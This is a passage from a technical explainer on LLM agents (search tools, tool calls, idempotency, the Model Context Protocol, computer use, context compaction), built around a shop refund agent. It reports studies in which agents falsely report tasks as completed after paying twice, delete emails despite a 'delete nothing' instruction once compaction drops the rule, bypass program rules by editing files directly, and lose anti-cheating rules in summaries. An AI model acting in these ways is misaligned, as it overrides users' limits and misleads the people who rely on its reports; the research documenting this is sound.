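| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 93.1 | 55.2 | 75.9 | 67.2 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87.1 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 74.1 |
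| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 82.8 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.7 | 68.1 | 75.0 | 79.3 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.2 | 37.1 | 44.0 | 32.8 |

With inline results, grep beat vector search in all ten pairings, by 2 to 27 questions. The harness mattered about as much as the search method. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% in Chronos but 76.7% in Claude Code. When results went to a file instead, vector search won half of the pairings, and GPT-5.4 in Codex fell from 93.1% to 55.2% with grep. Sen and colleagues suggest that models can struggle with the extra work of finding, opening and using the file.

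The Chronos rows don't test grep alone, because Chronos gives the model the top 15 results of a vector search before the loop starts, even in the grep condition. But grep also won all five pairings in the companies' own harnesses, for which Sen and colleagues describe no initial vector search, so that search can't explain all of grep's wins. The questions also suit grep, since the answers are often dates, counts or preferences that appear word for word in the chat.

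A bigger problem is that the paper's two experiments disagree. The second adds irrelevant sessions in stages, and its last stage uses the full chat history with inline results, so it should roughly reproduce the first. Instead, Opus 4.6 with grep now scores 94.0% in Claude Code and 89.7% in Chronos, which reverses the order of the two harnesses. Haiku 4.5 with grep in Claude Code rises from 55.2% to 81.9%. Vector search scores higher in five of the nine pairings reported. Sen and colleagues don't explain these differences. Their study is reasonable evidence that the setup around a search can change scores by tens of points, but weak evidence that grep beats vector search.

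Chen and colleagues designed BrowseComp-Plus to isolate the effect of the retriever. Its questions come from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are short and easy to check but hard to find. Agents usually answer BrowseComp questions by searching the live web, so their scores depend on both the model and a search engine that outsiders can't inspect. For BrowseComp-Plus, OpenAI's o3 looked for supporting pages, and 14 students spent over 400 hours checking and supplementing them. The researchers then added misleading pages, which they found by searching the web for parts of each question.

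Every model tested did better with the best embedding model than with the keyword formula BM25. GPT-5's score rose from 55.9% to 70.1% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 14.3% to 36.8%, and both models made slightly fewer searches. A strong agent therefore can't fully make up for a weak retriever by searching more.

BM25 differs from grep, though. In this test it returned the first 512 tokens of five documents, and the model could not read further. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its score with embeddings rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

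In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent grep and other shell commands to search the same collection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.0% with these tools and 69.0% with embedding-based search, and the run cost $1,016 instead of $1,440. The harness also differed between the two setups, so the gain can't all be attributed to the search method. In 142 of the 176 cases where only the shell agent was right, the embedding-based agent had found at least one document containing the answer. Li and colleagues conclude that the shell helps mainly with picking out and checking details inside documents.

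The advantage shrinks as the collection grows. On a sample of 100 questions, doubling the collection to about 200,000 documents cut the shell agent's accuracy by 13.6 points and more than doubled its tool calls. At 400,000 documents, it got only 37.5% right. Embedding-based search seems to degrade less as the collection grows. When Chen and colleagues expanded their collection almost a hundredfold, the share of evidence in its top five results fell only from 14.5% to 11.6%. *GrepSeek* adds that exact matching can miss a name because of an accent and doesn't rank results by relevance.

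Results also vary with the documents and the model. *Keyword search is all you need* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3 Sonnet, a much older model, as a keyword-search agent. Across five sets of documents, its answers scored on average 91% as high as those of a fixed vector pipeline, though they scored higher on company filings. For code, *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) cites a study in which agents that explored the files found the relevant lines better than classical retrieval did.

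Du and colleagues gave an agent a keyword search, an embedding-based search and a tool for reading a whole chunk. Both searches return only the matching sentences, and the model decides which chunks to read in full. With GPT-5-mini, this agent answered 74.1% of one set of multi-hop questions correctly, compared with 66.2% for an agent with only embedding-based search and 52.8% for a fixed pipeline. It retrieved about 5,700 tokens per question, a tenth as many as the agent with only embedding-based search.

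No single tool accounts for the gain. Removing the keyword search lowered the score by 1.5 points, and removing the embedding-based search lowered it by 4.7. The older GPT-4o-mini gained much less from the full set of tools, and on two of the five datasets it scored lower than a method with one search over a graph of facts.

### Research agents and their citations

A research agent uses this kind of loop to write a report with sources. The searching itself has improved. On the fixed collection of BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 scored 70.1% in August 2025, and Li and colleagues reached 80.0% in May 2026. These scores aren't comparable with scores on the live web. *CORE* (2026) uses two newer variants that are harder to search, one with about 6.1 million Wikipedia articles and another built on a web collection of 400 billion tokens.

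These scores cover only the final answer. Chen and colleagues also compared each agent's citations with the documents that people had marked as evidence. With embedding-based search, 83% of the documents GPT-5 cited were marked as evidence, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 cited 62% of all the marked documents. These percentages don't measure whether a cited document supports the particular sentence it is cited for.

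Studies of individual claims give mixed results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that on DRBench, a 2025 benchmark, the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a 2026 set of 100 tasks taken from real use of the search service Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

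The grading rules can matter as much as the systems being graded. The judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* counts a citation as relevant if the source supports some of the sentence's key points. Under that rule, the refund agent could write that Halden Home accepts free returns within 14 days, cite a page that states only the 14-day limit, and pass.

*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that their links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest result for every provider. More searching lowered factual accuracy but did not change link quality. A reader who only checks that a link opens and is on the right subject would miss most of these errors.

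### Is search just one more tool?

Developers often treat retrieval as one tool among many. This fits the loop equations, where a query is an action $a_t$ and the results are the next observation $o_{t+1}$. It also explains why reinforcement learning can train a model to search, and why GPT-5.4 can lose 38 points when only the way it receives search results changes.

Reading is less safe than it looks because the results enter the context $c_t$ and normally stay there, where they affect each action that follows. The shop has an obvious reason to limit refunds, which change the state of the world $s_t$, but it can easily let every policy search through unchecked because searches don't change its records. If the agent opens Halden Outdoor's page by mistake and reads that returns are free for 60 days, it may refund a toaster that came back after six weeks. The payment tool would receive an ordinary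 refund request for the right order and amount.

Searching can also do harm directly. An agent that puts a customer's name and address into a web search discloses them to the company that runs the search engine. The shop can block such queries in the harness. The harness could catch a refund based on the wrong page only by looking up the seller's return period itself before paying.

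## How a model's text becomes an action

When the refund agent refunds £42 for the cracked kettle, the model writes one short piece of text and ordinary software makes the payment. Agents that click on a screen or move a robot arm work the same way. The text has to reach the right program unchanged, and the result has to get back to the model.

### One refund, step by step

Before the run starts, the harness puts a description of each tool into the context. The shop might describe its refund tool like this:

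```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund all or part of a paid order to the original card. Amounts are in pence.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}$"},
      "amount": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

This is JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. The part under "inputSchema" is the tool's schema, which lists the arguments a call must contain and the form each must take. Here the order number has to be four digits and the amount a whole number. After looking up the order, the model writes its call in the same format:

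```json
{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "4417", "amount": 4200}}
```

The harness checks the call against the schema. If the order number is missing or the amount is "forty-two pounds", it rejects the call and returns an error message that the model can use to correct the mistake. But the schema describes only the form of a call and contains no facts about the shop's customers, so the harness accepts an amount of 42, which would refund 42 pence instead of £42, and it accepts order 4471, which belongs to someone else.

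If the call passes, the harness runs the tool, which contacts the payment service. The next observation might be a status of "accepted" with a reference number.

Many systems prevent malformed calls instead of rejecting them afterwards, using a technique called constrained decoding. The software that runs the model turns the schema into a set of rules, and at each step it works out which tokens could still lead to a valid call. It gives every other token a probability of zero and scales up the rest:

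$$p'(v\mid c)=\frac{m(v)\,p_\theta(v\mid c)}{\sum_u m(u)\,p_\theta(u\mid c)}$$

Here $c$ is the context, including the part of the call already written, and $m(v)$ is 1 if token $v$ is allowed and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the model is about to write the amount and gives a probability of 0.50 to a quotation mark, 0.30 to 42, 0.10 to 4200 and 0.10 to various words (treating each number as one token). The schema requires an integer, so the probabilities of the quotation mark and the words become 0. The probability of 42 rises to 0.75 and that of 4200 to 0.25. The call is certain to be valid and will probably refund 42 pence.

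Constrained decoding can also hide missing information. If the customer never gave an order number, an unconstrained model might write "unknown", which the schema check would catch. Under the constraint, a model that has started the call has to produce four digits, so it invents them. The model therefore needs an alternative to making the call, such as asking the customer for the number.

### Requested, run and used

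*Deeper Dive* (Moore, 2026) distinguishes between requesting a tool, running it successfully and using its result correctly. A model can write "I have refunded your order" without producing a tool call, in which case no refund is issued. It can also write a correct call that is altered before it reaches the tool.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, measured how often shell commands, the typed instructions that coding agents use to run programs, do not execute as intended. A command passes through several pieces of software before it reaches its target, and each one reads and rewrites it. For example, one may strip the quotation marks from `console.log("test")`, so the program looks for a variable called `test` instead of printing the word. Because rerunning old commands would be unsafe, Yang and colleagues replaced the program at each stage with one that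 only reported what it received.

The main data were 47,828 commands that Claude Code and Codex had run on Windows for six developers at one company. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error in 80.7% of cases. When failures in this data were judged from the trajectory alone, 95.1% were attributed to the model, although the software between the model's output and the executed command had caused more than half.

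Some of these faults are specific to Windows, and a refund call with two short arguments gives a shell little to garble. But all ten harnesses that Yang and colleagues measured changed some calls, so a coding agent's failure rate partly reflects its harness. Their repair either sends the command by a route that the faulty stage doesn't interpret, such as a file, or refuses to run it. On their own benchmark, the repair recovered 79.2% of the failures that involved a changed call.

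The result can also be lost on its way back to the model. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) describes a bug report in which tools ran successfully but their results did not properly return to the context. With this fault, a completed refund would look to the refund agent as if it had not happened.

Even when the result arrives, the model may claim more than the result supports. *Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by storing every action, its input and its result in an "evidence bank". A second model judges whether each piece of the agent's reasoning follows from the evidence collected by that point. If the payment service has only replied "accepted", a claim that the money has reached the customer's account fails the check. The rule is strict, since even a true statement fails if the agent's model knows it only from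 training.

Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 95.2% of steps correctly with the evidence bank and 89.7% without it. However, the researchers inserted the unsupported statements themselves, and these may be easier to spot than the ones agents make.

### When a refund times out

Two of the refund agent's tools only read. The agent can repeat a policy search or an order lookup and lose only time. The other two tools write, meaning they change something outside the model. Some writes are easy to reverse, such as adding a note to an order. But the agent can't take back a message the customer has read, and the shop can recover a refund only if she agrees to return it.

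A write is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent, but sending £42 normally isn't. This matters when the harness sends the refund, the payment service pays, and the connection fails before the reply arrives. The agent receives only "timeout", which it would also receive if the request had never arrived or were still waiting in a queue.

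An idempotency key, a unique label that the caller attaches to the request, resolves the ambiguity. The payment service stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result instead of paying again. The table shows how much the customer receives in each case, assuming the service has no other check for repeated refunds.

| After the timeout, the agent | First request failed | First request still in progress | Refund paid, reply lost |
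|---|---|---|---|
| retries with the same key | £42 | £42 | £42 |
| retries with a new key or none | £42 | £84 | £84 |
| does not retry | £0 | £42 | £42 |

An agent can instead look up the order before retrying, which works if the records are up to date and the first request is no longer in progress. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that this can't work in general. Suppose an agent always completes the refund within ten minutes when the first request has been lost. It must then send a second request within those ten minutes. If the first request is only delayed, and its effect doesn't appear in the records until after the ten minutes are up, the agent sees the same timeout and the same empty records. It therefore sends the second request, and the customer gets paid twice. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

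Li tested this in a simulation of six services, with 25,930 runs across nine models. The agents had instructions to do everything exactly once. When a lookup could show what had happened, the strongest models repeated a completed action in 0.5% of runs and weaker models in 18%. When the first request was still in progress, the strongest models repeated it in 56% of runs. Offering a key on every write cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The agents used a key in 98% of runs, and every remaining duplicate involved a first attempt without a key or a retry with a different one.

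The billing service in Li's simulation makes refunds safe to repeat, so they were not the problem there. A real service may offer some protection by refusing to refund more than the customer paid. That would stop a second £42 refund on a £42 kettle, but a £10 refund for a scratched lid could still go out twice.

Keys have limits too. Stripe, a payment company, returns an error if a caller reuses a key with different details, and may delete a key once it is 24 hours old. A retry after the key is deleted counts as a new request. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore advises callers to stop retrying after 24 hours and find out what happened to the original payment.

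*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and a block of time. If the blocks are an hour long, a refund sent at 14:59 and retried at 15:01 gets two different keys and could be paid twice. Two genuine refunds of £10 on the same order within one block would get the same key, and the customer would receive only one of them. A safer key would be a refund number that the shop creates before the first attempt.

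Models can also pick the wrong key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a timed-out task, the valid key and the rules for using it. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the key in all 40 decisions. When the prompt also listed an invalid key as a "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions, retried with the invalid one in 11 and left the problem unresolved in 19. When the prompt instead called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", Luna chose the valid one in 39. Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. The test used only four simulated software tasks. A harness can avoid the problem by attaching the key itself. In Li's simulation, when every write had a key and the harness attached it, 99% of runs produced exactly the right set of actions.

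### The Model Context Protocol

The shop could write its own code to connect the agent to the payment service, but that code might not work in another company's harness. With ten harnesses and fifty services, developers might need 500 connectors. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that reduces this to ten clients and fifty servers.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and an MCP client is the part of the harness that talks to it. The client sends a "tools/list" request and gets back the name, description and schema of each tool. The harness puts these in the context. When the model writes a call, the client sends the server a "tools/call" request with the tool's name and arguments, and the server runs the tool and returns the result. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of its latest revision, gives this example of the core of such a request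 (shortened here):

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search", "arguments": {"q": "otters"}}}
```

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. It gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in 2025, according to TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*. Core maintainers run the protocol with community working groups. In August 2026, two lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky, set out its next priorities in *The New MCP Roadmap*. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million downloads a month of the software kits for building clients and servers. Automated systems often download the same package many times, so this figure doesn't measure the number of users.

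The latest revision, from 28 July 2026, makes the protocol stateless. Clients used to open a session, and later requests often had to reach the same machine. Each request now carries all the protocol information it needs, so any copy of the server can answer it. To keep track of something between calls, such as a half-finished order, a server returns a reference that the model includes as an argument in later ones. The announcement says this works better than hidden session data because the model can see the reference, though the model also has to copy it correctly.

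A tool can now also return a request for more input, such as a customer's confirmation of the amount. The client then resends the original call with the answer attached.

The revision doesn't solve the timeout problem. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog (2026), a client that loses its connection before the reply arrives must resend the request under a new request ID. The server may already have paid the refund by then, and the new ID can't show that both requests are for the same refund. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance published two months before the revision, notes that MCP doesn't enforce idempotency itself. The shop's refund tool therefore needs an idempotency key among its own arguments.

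Since March 2025, servers have also been able to mark a tool as read-only or destructive, according to an earlier changelog from Model Context Protocol (2025). A harness could use these labels to run lookups automatically but ask a person to approve refunds. The labels are only as trustworthy as the server that supplies them, because a malicious server can mislabel its tools.

### Choosing among hundreds of tools

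A standard makes it easy to connect too many tools. If each description takes 200 tokens, 300 tools take 60,000. Rereading the descriptions for each of the five tool calls in the kettle run would use 300,000 input tokens. The discount for repeated input usually applies only if the start of the context stays identical, so the July revision recommends that servers list their tools in a fixed order.

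Too many tools also lead to worse choices, according to ITmedia's Japanese report on the August roadmap, *MCPが最新ロードマップを発表*. The shop's agent might have to choose among "issue_refund", "reverse_charge" and "issue_store_credit", all with similar descriptions. The roadmap's plan is to show the model a small set of tools first and reveal others as the conversation requires.

Tool search already works in much this way. The harness gives the model one tool for searching the descriptions and loads only those that match. In the kettle example, the search tool and the four tools the agent needs would take 1,000 tokens per step instead of 60,000. Tool search is a form of retrieval and fails in the same ways. A search for "give money back" might return the store-credit tool and miss the refund tool, and the model can't choose a tool it hasn't seen. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong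 and colleagues, 2026) describes an early system, AnyTool, that narrowed a large library of tools in stages before choosing.

Tool search shortens the descriptions but not the results. Suppose the shop recalls a kettle and asks the agent which of 200 buyers have not yet had a refund. At 150 tokens per order, the records take up 30,000 tokens. If the agent looks up one order per step, it rereads all the earlier records each time, which comes to about 3 million input tokens by the end. Asking for many orders in one step avoids the rereading, but all 30,000 tokens still enter the context. Some agents instead write a short program that calls the tools:

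```python
unpaid = []
for order_id in recalled_orders:
    if look_up_order(order_id)["refunded"] == 0:
        unpaid.append(order_id)
print(unpaid)
```

Only the printed list goes back to the model, so the task might use a few hundred tokens beyond the descriptions. The program also does the counting and comparing, which a model reading 200 records could get wrong. Arunkumar and colleagues describe a general shift from JSON calls to this approach, known as "code as action".

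The drawback is that the model doesn't see the intermediate results. This does little harm when the program only looks things up, but if it issues refunds in a loop, one wrong condition could refund 200 people before the model sees any results. Code that automatically retries failed writes is especially risky. In Li's simulation, automatic retries outside the model's control cut the share of runs with exactly the right actions from 72% to 50%. The harness can still check each refund if every call inside the program has to go through the harness.

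### How models learn to call tools

Early agents relied on instructions and examples in the context, and their models had no training in the use of tools. Toolformer, from 2023, put the skill into the weights. It started with ordinary text, had a language model insert possible tool calls at various points, and ran them. It kept a call only if the result made the following words easier to predict:

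$$\min(L_{\text{no call}},\,L_{\text{call only}})-L_{\text{call + result}}\ge\tau$$

$L$ is the model's prediction error on the words that follow, and $\tau$ is the smallest reduction in that error for which a call is kept. Take the sentence "The kettle costs £35 before 20% tax, so the customer pays £42." A calculator call that returns 42 just before the last number makes that number much easier to predict, so the call is kept. Toolformer then trained the model on the text with the remaining calls. Nobody had to label where a tool would help, but each call was independent of the others, so the model never learned to use one result to choose the next call.

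The next step was supervised training on whole trajectories. Hu and colleagues describe ToolAlpaca, which used examples generated by stronger models, and ToolLLM, which extended this training to thousands of real services. The model learns the call format well by reproducing the calls in these examples, but it gets little practice in recovering from errors because most of the examples are successful runs.

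Reinforcement learning instead rewards the outcome, as in training models to search. For the refund agent, the reward could be 1 if a test database ends with a single £42 refund on order 4417 and no other changes. Hu and colleagues cite ReTool, which used this kind of training to help a model identify when a tool was unnecessary.

The reward has to measure more than whether the order has been refunded, because otherwise a model that refunds it twice earns as much as one that refunds it once. Li makes the same criticism of earlier tests of recovery from tool failures, which score only whether the task succeeded. When Li removed the instruction to act exactly once, the weaker and faster models produced markedly more duplicates, while the strongest were unaffected. Better training may explain the difference, though the experiment doesn't test that.

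### Where calls go wrong

Testing agents on real services is difficult. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) notes that most published MCP servers don't start and respond without extra work. MCPZoo, the largest effort to collect them, gathered 64,611 servers and used a team of agents to repair them, which left 37,288 usable. Many benchmarks therefore use simulated services or a small selection of working ones.

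*MCP-Atlas* (2026) has 1,000 tasks across 36 servers, all of them real, and 220 tools. Each task includes plausible tools that the agent doesn't need, to test whether it can find the right one. People checked the tasks by hand. *MCP-Atlas* criticises benchmarks in which a language model grades the whole answer, because a wordy reply and a terse one may get different scores even if both are correct.

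Small differences in score on tool-calling benchmarks mean little. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* cites work by Bhat and colleagues, who found that automatic graders disagreed with people 18.5% of the time across four families of these benchmarks. Repeated runs of one setup differed by as much as 18.9 points.

*Agent Seer* (2026) gives a detailed breakdown of errors in calls that its own system generated from tool specifications, not in calls made by an agent at work. The choice of tool was fully correct in 77% of cases and completely wrong in 4%. Arguments were fully correct in 42%, and most of the rest were partly right. Of the 360 cases with faulty arguments, the main fault was a wrong value in 223 and a missing argument or an error in an argument's name, type or format in 93. Schemas and constrained decoding could therefore have prevented about a quarter of these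 faults at most. The amount of 42 instead of 4200 is a wrong value, which the shop can catch only by comparing the call with the order.

False reports of success are harder for the customer to notice. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had repeated an action. A customer who had received £84 would get a message saying that her £42 was on its way, and the shop would find the error only by comparing the payment service's records with its own orders.

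## What the agent perceives and remembers

A language-model agent perceives the world through observations. Software turns part of the world's state, $s_t$, into text or an image, and the harness puts this into the context as $o_t$. The observation is always partial. The shop's order lookup returns the item, the price, the delivery date and any earlier refund, but not the courier's photograph of a crushed box if whoever wrote the tool left that field out. A tool that fetches web pages may stop after a fixed number of tokens, just before the exception to a refund rule. A screenshot shows one screen at one moment, and a robot's cameras and sensors have similar limits.

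The agent also receives most observations only because it requested them. If the customer with the cracked kettle writes again to say she would prefer a replacement, the refund agent can consider her message only if it checks for new messages or the harness adds them to the context automatically.

### Using a computer through its screen

Many programs offer no tools for an agent to call, only windows and buttons for people. An agent can still operate them through what developers call computer use. The harness takes a screenshot, the model writes an action such as a click or some typing, and the harness carries it out and takes another screenshot. On a web page, the harness can instead supply the page structure, a text list of the buttons, links and fields. The same click then looks different in the two designs:

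```text
click(x=842, y=516)     # a point in the screenshot
click(element=17)       # item 17 in the page structure
```

An agent that selects elements from the page structure can't miss its target by a few pixels, but the structure may omit anything the page draws as a picture, and it may include buttons that a person can't see. Clicking at coordinates on a screenshot works in any program but depends on exact positions. If the harness halves the screenshot's width and height to save tokens, it has to double the model's coordinates before it clicks. A wrong tool call often returns an error message, but a click on an empty part of the screen usually returns another screenshot that looks the same.

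Agents have become much better at locating items on a screen. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this skill on screenshots of professional software, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 92.7% for the new model, up from 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Timing errors are harder to fix. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, includes a hotel booking page with a pop-up that keeps moving. Suppose its close button is 30 pixels wide and moves 20 pixels a second. If the model takes five seconds to respond, the button will have moved 100 pixels and the click will miss. The model could aim ahead of the button if it knew the button's speed, but a single screenshot shows only its position.

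Letting the model write several actions per step saves time, but the model gets no new screenshot between them. The tradeoff seems worthwhile. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the benchmark's tasks this way, averaging 103 steps, compared with 18.5% and 190 steps when it took one action per step.

### Long tasks on a real desktop

The benchmark has 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, bank records and emails. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The benchmark scores the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Full completion is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed, which Epoch AI, a research institute, describes as weighted. If a task had 27 equal checkpoints and a wrong account code failed one of them, the expense claim would score 96% partial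 credit but count as zero towards full completion.

When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, at about $72 a task. GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0% and had a partial score of 49.5%, at about $25 a task. The same family of agents scored around 80% on the first OSWorld, whose tasks take a person about two minutes.

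Task length explains only part of the difference. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes and none of those that take over 163 minutes. But by partial score, only 11% of the tasks that people finish in under half an hour were easy for the agents, and 44% were hard. These short tasks often needed quick reactions or a visual check of the result.

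Much of the trouble came from information that the agents never received or didn't act on. In one task, the agent fills in a workbook of purchase orders while colleagues change the rules in a team chat. Claude Opus 4.7 worked through the visible program and kept the workbook intact, but missed a colleague's approval in the chat. GPT-5.5 edited the underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Across the benchmark, 78% of GPT-5.5's effort went to code, files and other direct routes, which are fast but can bypass rules that only the visible program enforces.

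Scores have risen since June. The table uses figures collected by Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results.

| System | Run by | Full completion | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark's developers | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% | Release not stated |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% | Release not stated |
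| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% | August release |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% | Modified tasks and grading |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Not listed | 69.2% | Offline tasks only |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Not listed | 72.6% | Offline tasks only |

The rows don't form a ranking. The August release changed both tasks and grading, so some of the rise may not come from better agents. The partial scores seem fairly reproducible, since Anthropic, the benchmark's developers and Snorkel AI (which helped build the benchmark) each reported a separate score for Claude Opus 5, and all three lie between 68.3% and 70.6%. Even the agent with the highest full-completion score finished fewer than half of the tasks.

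### Why more context can lower accuracy

A model can also fail to use information already in its context window. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), *Lost in the Middle* (first appeared in 2023) showed that models underuse material in the middle of the window. Researchers now call the wider decline in accuracy as the input grows "context rot" and disagree about its cause.

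*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that longer inputs by themselves make models less accurate. In tests of five models on four tasks, accuracy fell as inputs grew longer, even when the model could retrieve everything relevant and the researchers had removed all distractions.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) attributes errors in long contexts to competing statements rather than length. The models had to look up one value in a context of 512 to 32,000 tokens, filled with either neutral text or statements in the same format as the evidence. With neutral text, four of the five models stayed at 97–100% accuracy, one of them up to 32,000 tokens and the other three up to 4,000. A few sentences that contradicted the evidence eliminated most of the accuracy. The researchers also object to measuring the effect of length by masking, which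 hides filler from the model. At 32,000 tokens, masking the filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it.

Both could be right, since looking up a value is simpler than many tasks, and extra length may do more harm when the model has to reason with what it finds. Competition probably matters more for agents, because they produce competing statements as they work. In the kettle run, the first lookup of order 4417 returned no earlier refund and the second returned a refund of £42. Both records stayed in the context, although only the second was still true.

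Newer models are much better at finding things in long inputs. MRCR is a test that hides eight similar items in a long conversation and asks for one of them. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on it between 512,000 and a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a lookup test doesn't measure whether an agent keeps working well as its context grows. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) studied four flagship models on three search benchmarks and found that they gave up or offered an uncertain wrong answer long before the context window was full, even on fairly easy questions. The remedies it tested worked mostly by keeping the context shorter, which led the models to search further.

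### Making room in the context window

The simplest remedy is truncation, in which the harness drops the oldest messages. This is cheap, but the oldest message usually contains the task.

In a more selective method, the harness replaces old tool results with short placeholders but keeps the name and arguments of each call. The refund agent could then see that it had looked up order 4417 and repeat the lookup if it needed the details. Clearing the results of writes is riskier, because without the reply "accepted", the context would contain a refund request with no outcome, much as it does after a timeout.

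Most coding agents also use compaction. When the context is nearly full, typically at 90–95% of the window, the harness prompts the model to summarise the work so far, discards the history and continues from the summary. Salle and colleagues compared five versions of compaction in one harness, OpenCode, on three benchmarks of long tasks. No version clearly beat a plain summary by the model doing the work.

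On PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine-learning papers, GPT-5.4 scored 0.59 with its own summaries and 0.43 with summaries written by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The same change lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.38 to 0.18, while Claude Opus 4.6 had no measurable drop. Saving the full history to a file for the agent to search later didn't help. Each score is based on two runs on each of three papers, so small differences mean little.

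Compaction may look safer in these tests than it is, because the agent's files stay on disk, where it can reread them. Salle and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent built on GPT-5 that used compaction scored 70.5 on the web questions of BrowseComp-Plus but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where an agent needs nearly all of the input to answer correctly.

Two other methods avoid a single running summary. The agent can keep notes in a file and add to them as it works. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an experimental version of this for GPT-6 Astra, which also lets the agent search earlier context windows. Alternatively, the harness can give part of the job to a sub-context, a fresh context window that returns only its result. To find which of 200 kettle buyers are still owed a refund, ten sub-contexts could each check 20 orders and return a short list. The main context stays small, but a mistake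 in one of the lists is hard to notice from there.

### How a summary loses a rule

Suppose the shop's manager writes: "Go through the 60 open damage claims and tell me which are valid. Don't pay anything until I've approved the list." After 41 claims the context is full, and the model writes this summary:

> Task: handle 60 damage claims. 41 checked, 33 valid (list below). Next: check the remaining 19, then refund the valid ones.

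The second sentence of the instructions is missing, but everything else the agent needs to continue is there. When the manager writes "carry on", the agent finishes checking and starts paying.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested almost exactly this with emails, after Meta's AI alignment director reported that an agent had deleted messages from her inbox. They told an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest deletions but delete nothing until told to. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. Afterwards, when a message such as "continue" told it to go on, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the rule. Repeating the rule straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so the agent sometimes broke the rule even when it was visible.

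Estimates of how often constraints survive vary widely. Wang and colleagues placed constraints in long histories and found that only 17% survived on average. Salle and colleagues found that 81% of 269 user constraints survived in 44 real coding sessions. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller open models and a constraint that appeared once, at the start of a history stitched together from other conversations. The real sessions came from Claude Code, and their most common kind of constraint described what to build, which a summary needs anyway. Only 6% of those disappeared, compared with 37% of constraints about what to leave alone.

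Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. One of the benchmarks gives the agent three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of them, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The first summary therefore kept 69% of the rules. If each rule had an independent 69% chance of surviving every summary, only about 3% would remain after ten, but 36% did. Differences between models probably explain much of this gap, since Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

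The summary prompt in this test already asked for constraints that should persist, so asking for them isn't enough to preserve them. Stronger wording by the user helps a little. In one setting, adding "This is an important constraint" raised survival from 9% to 22%.

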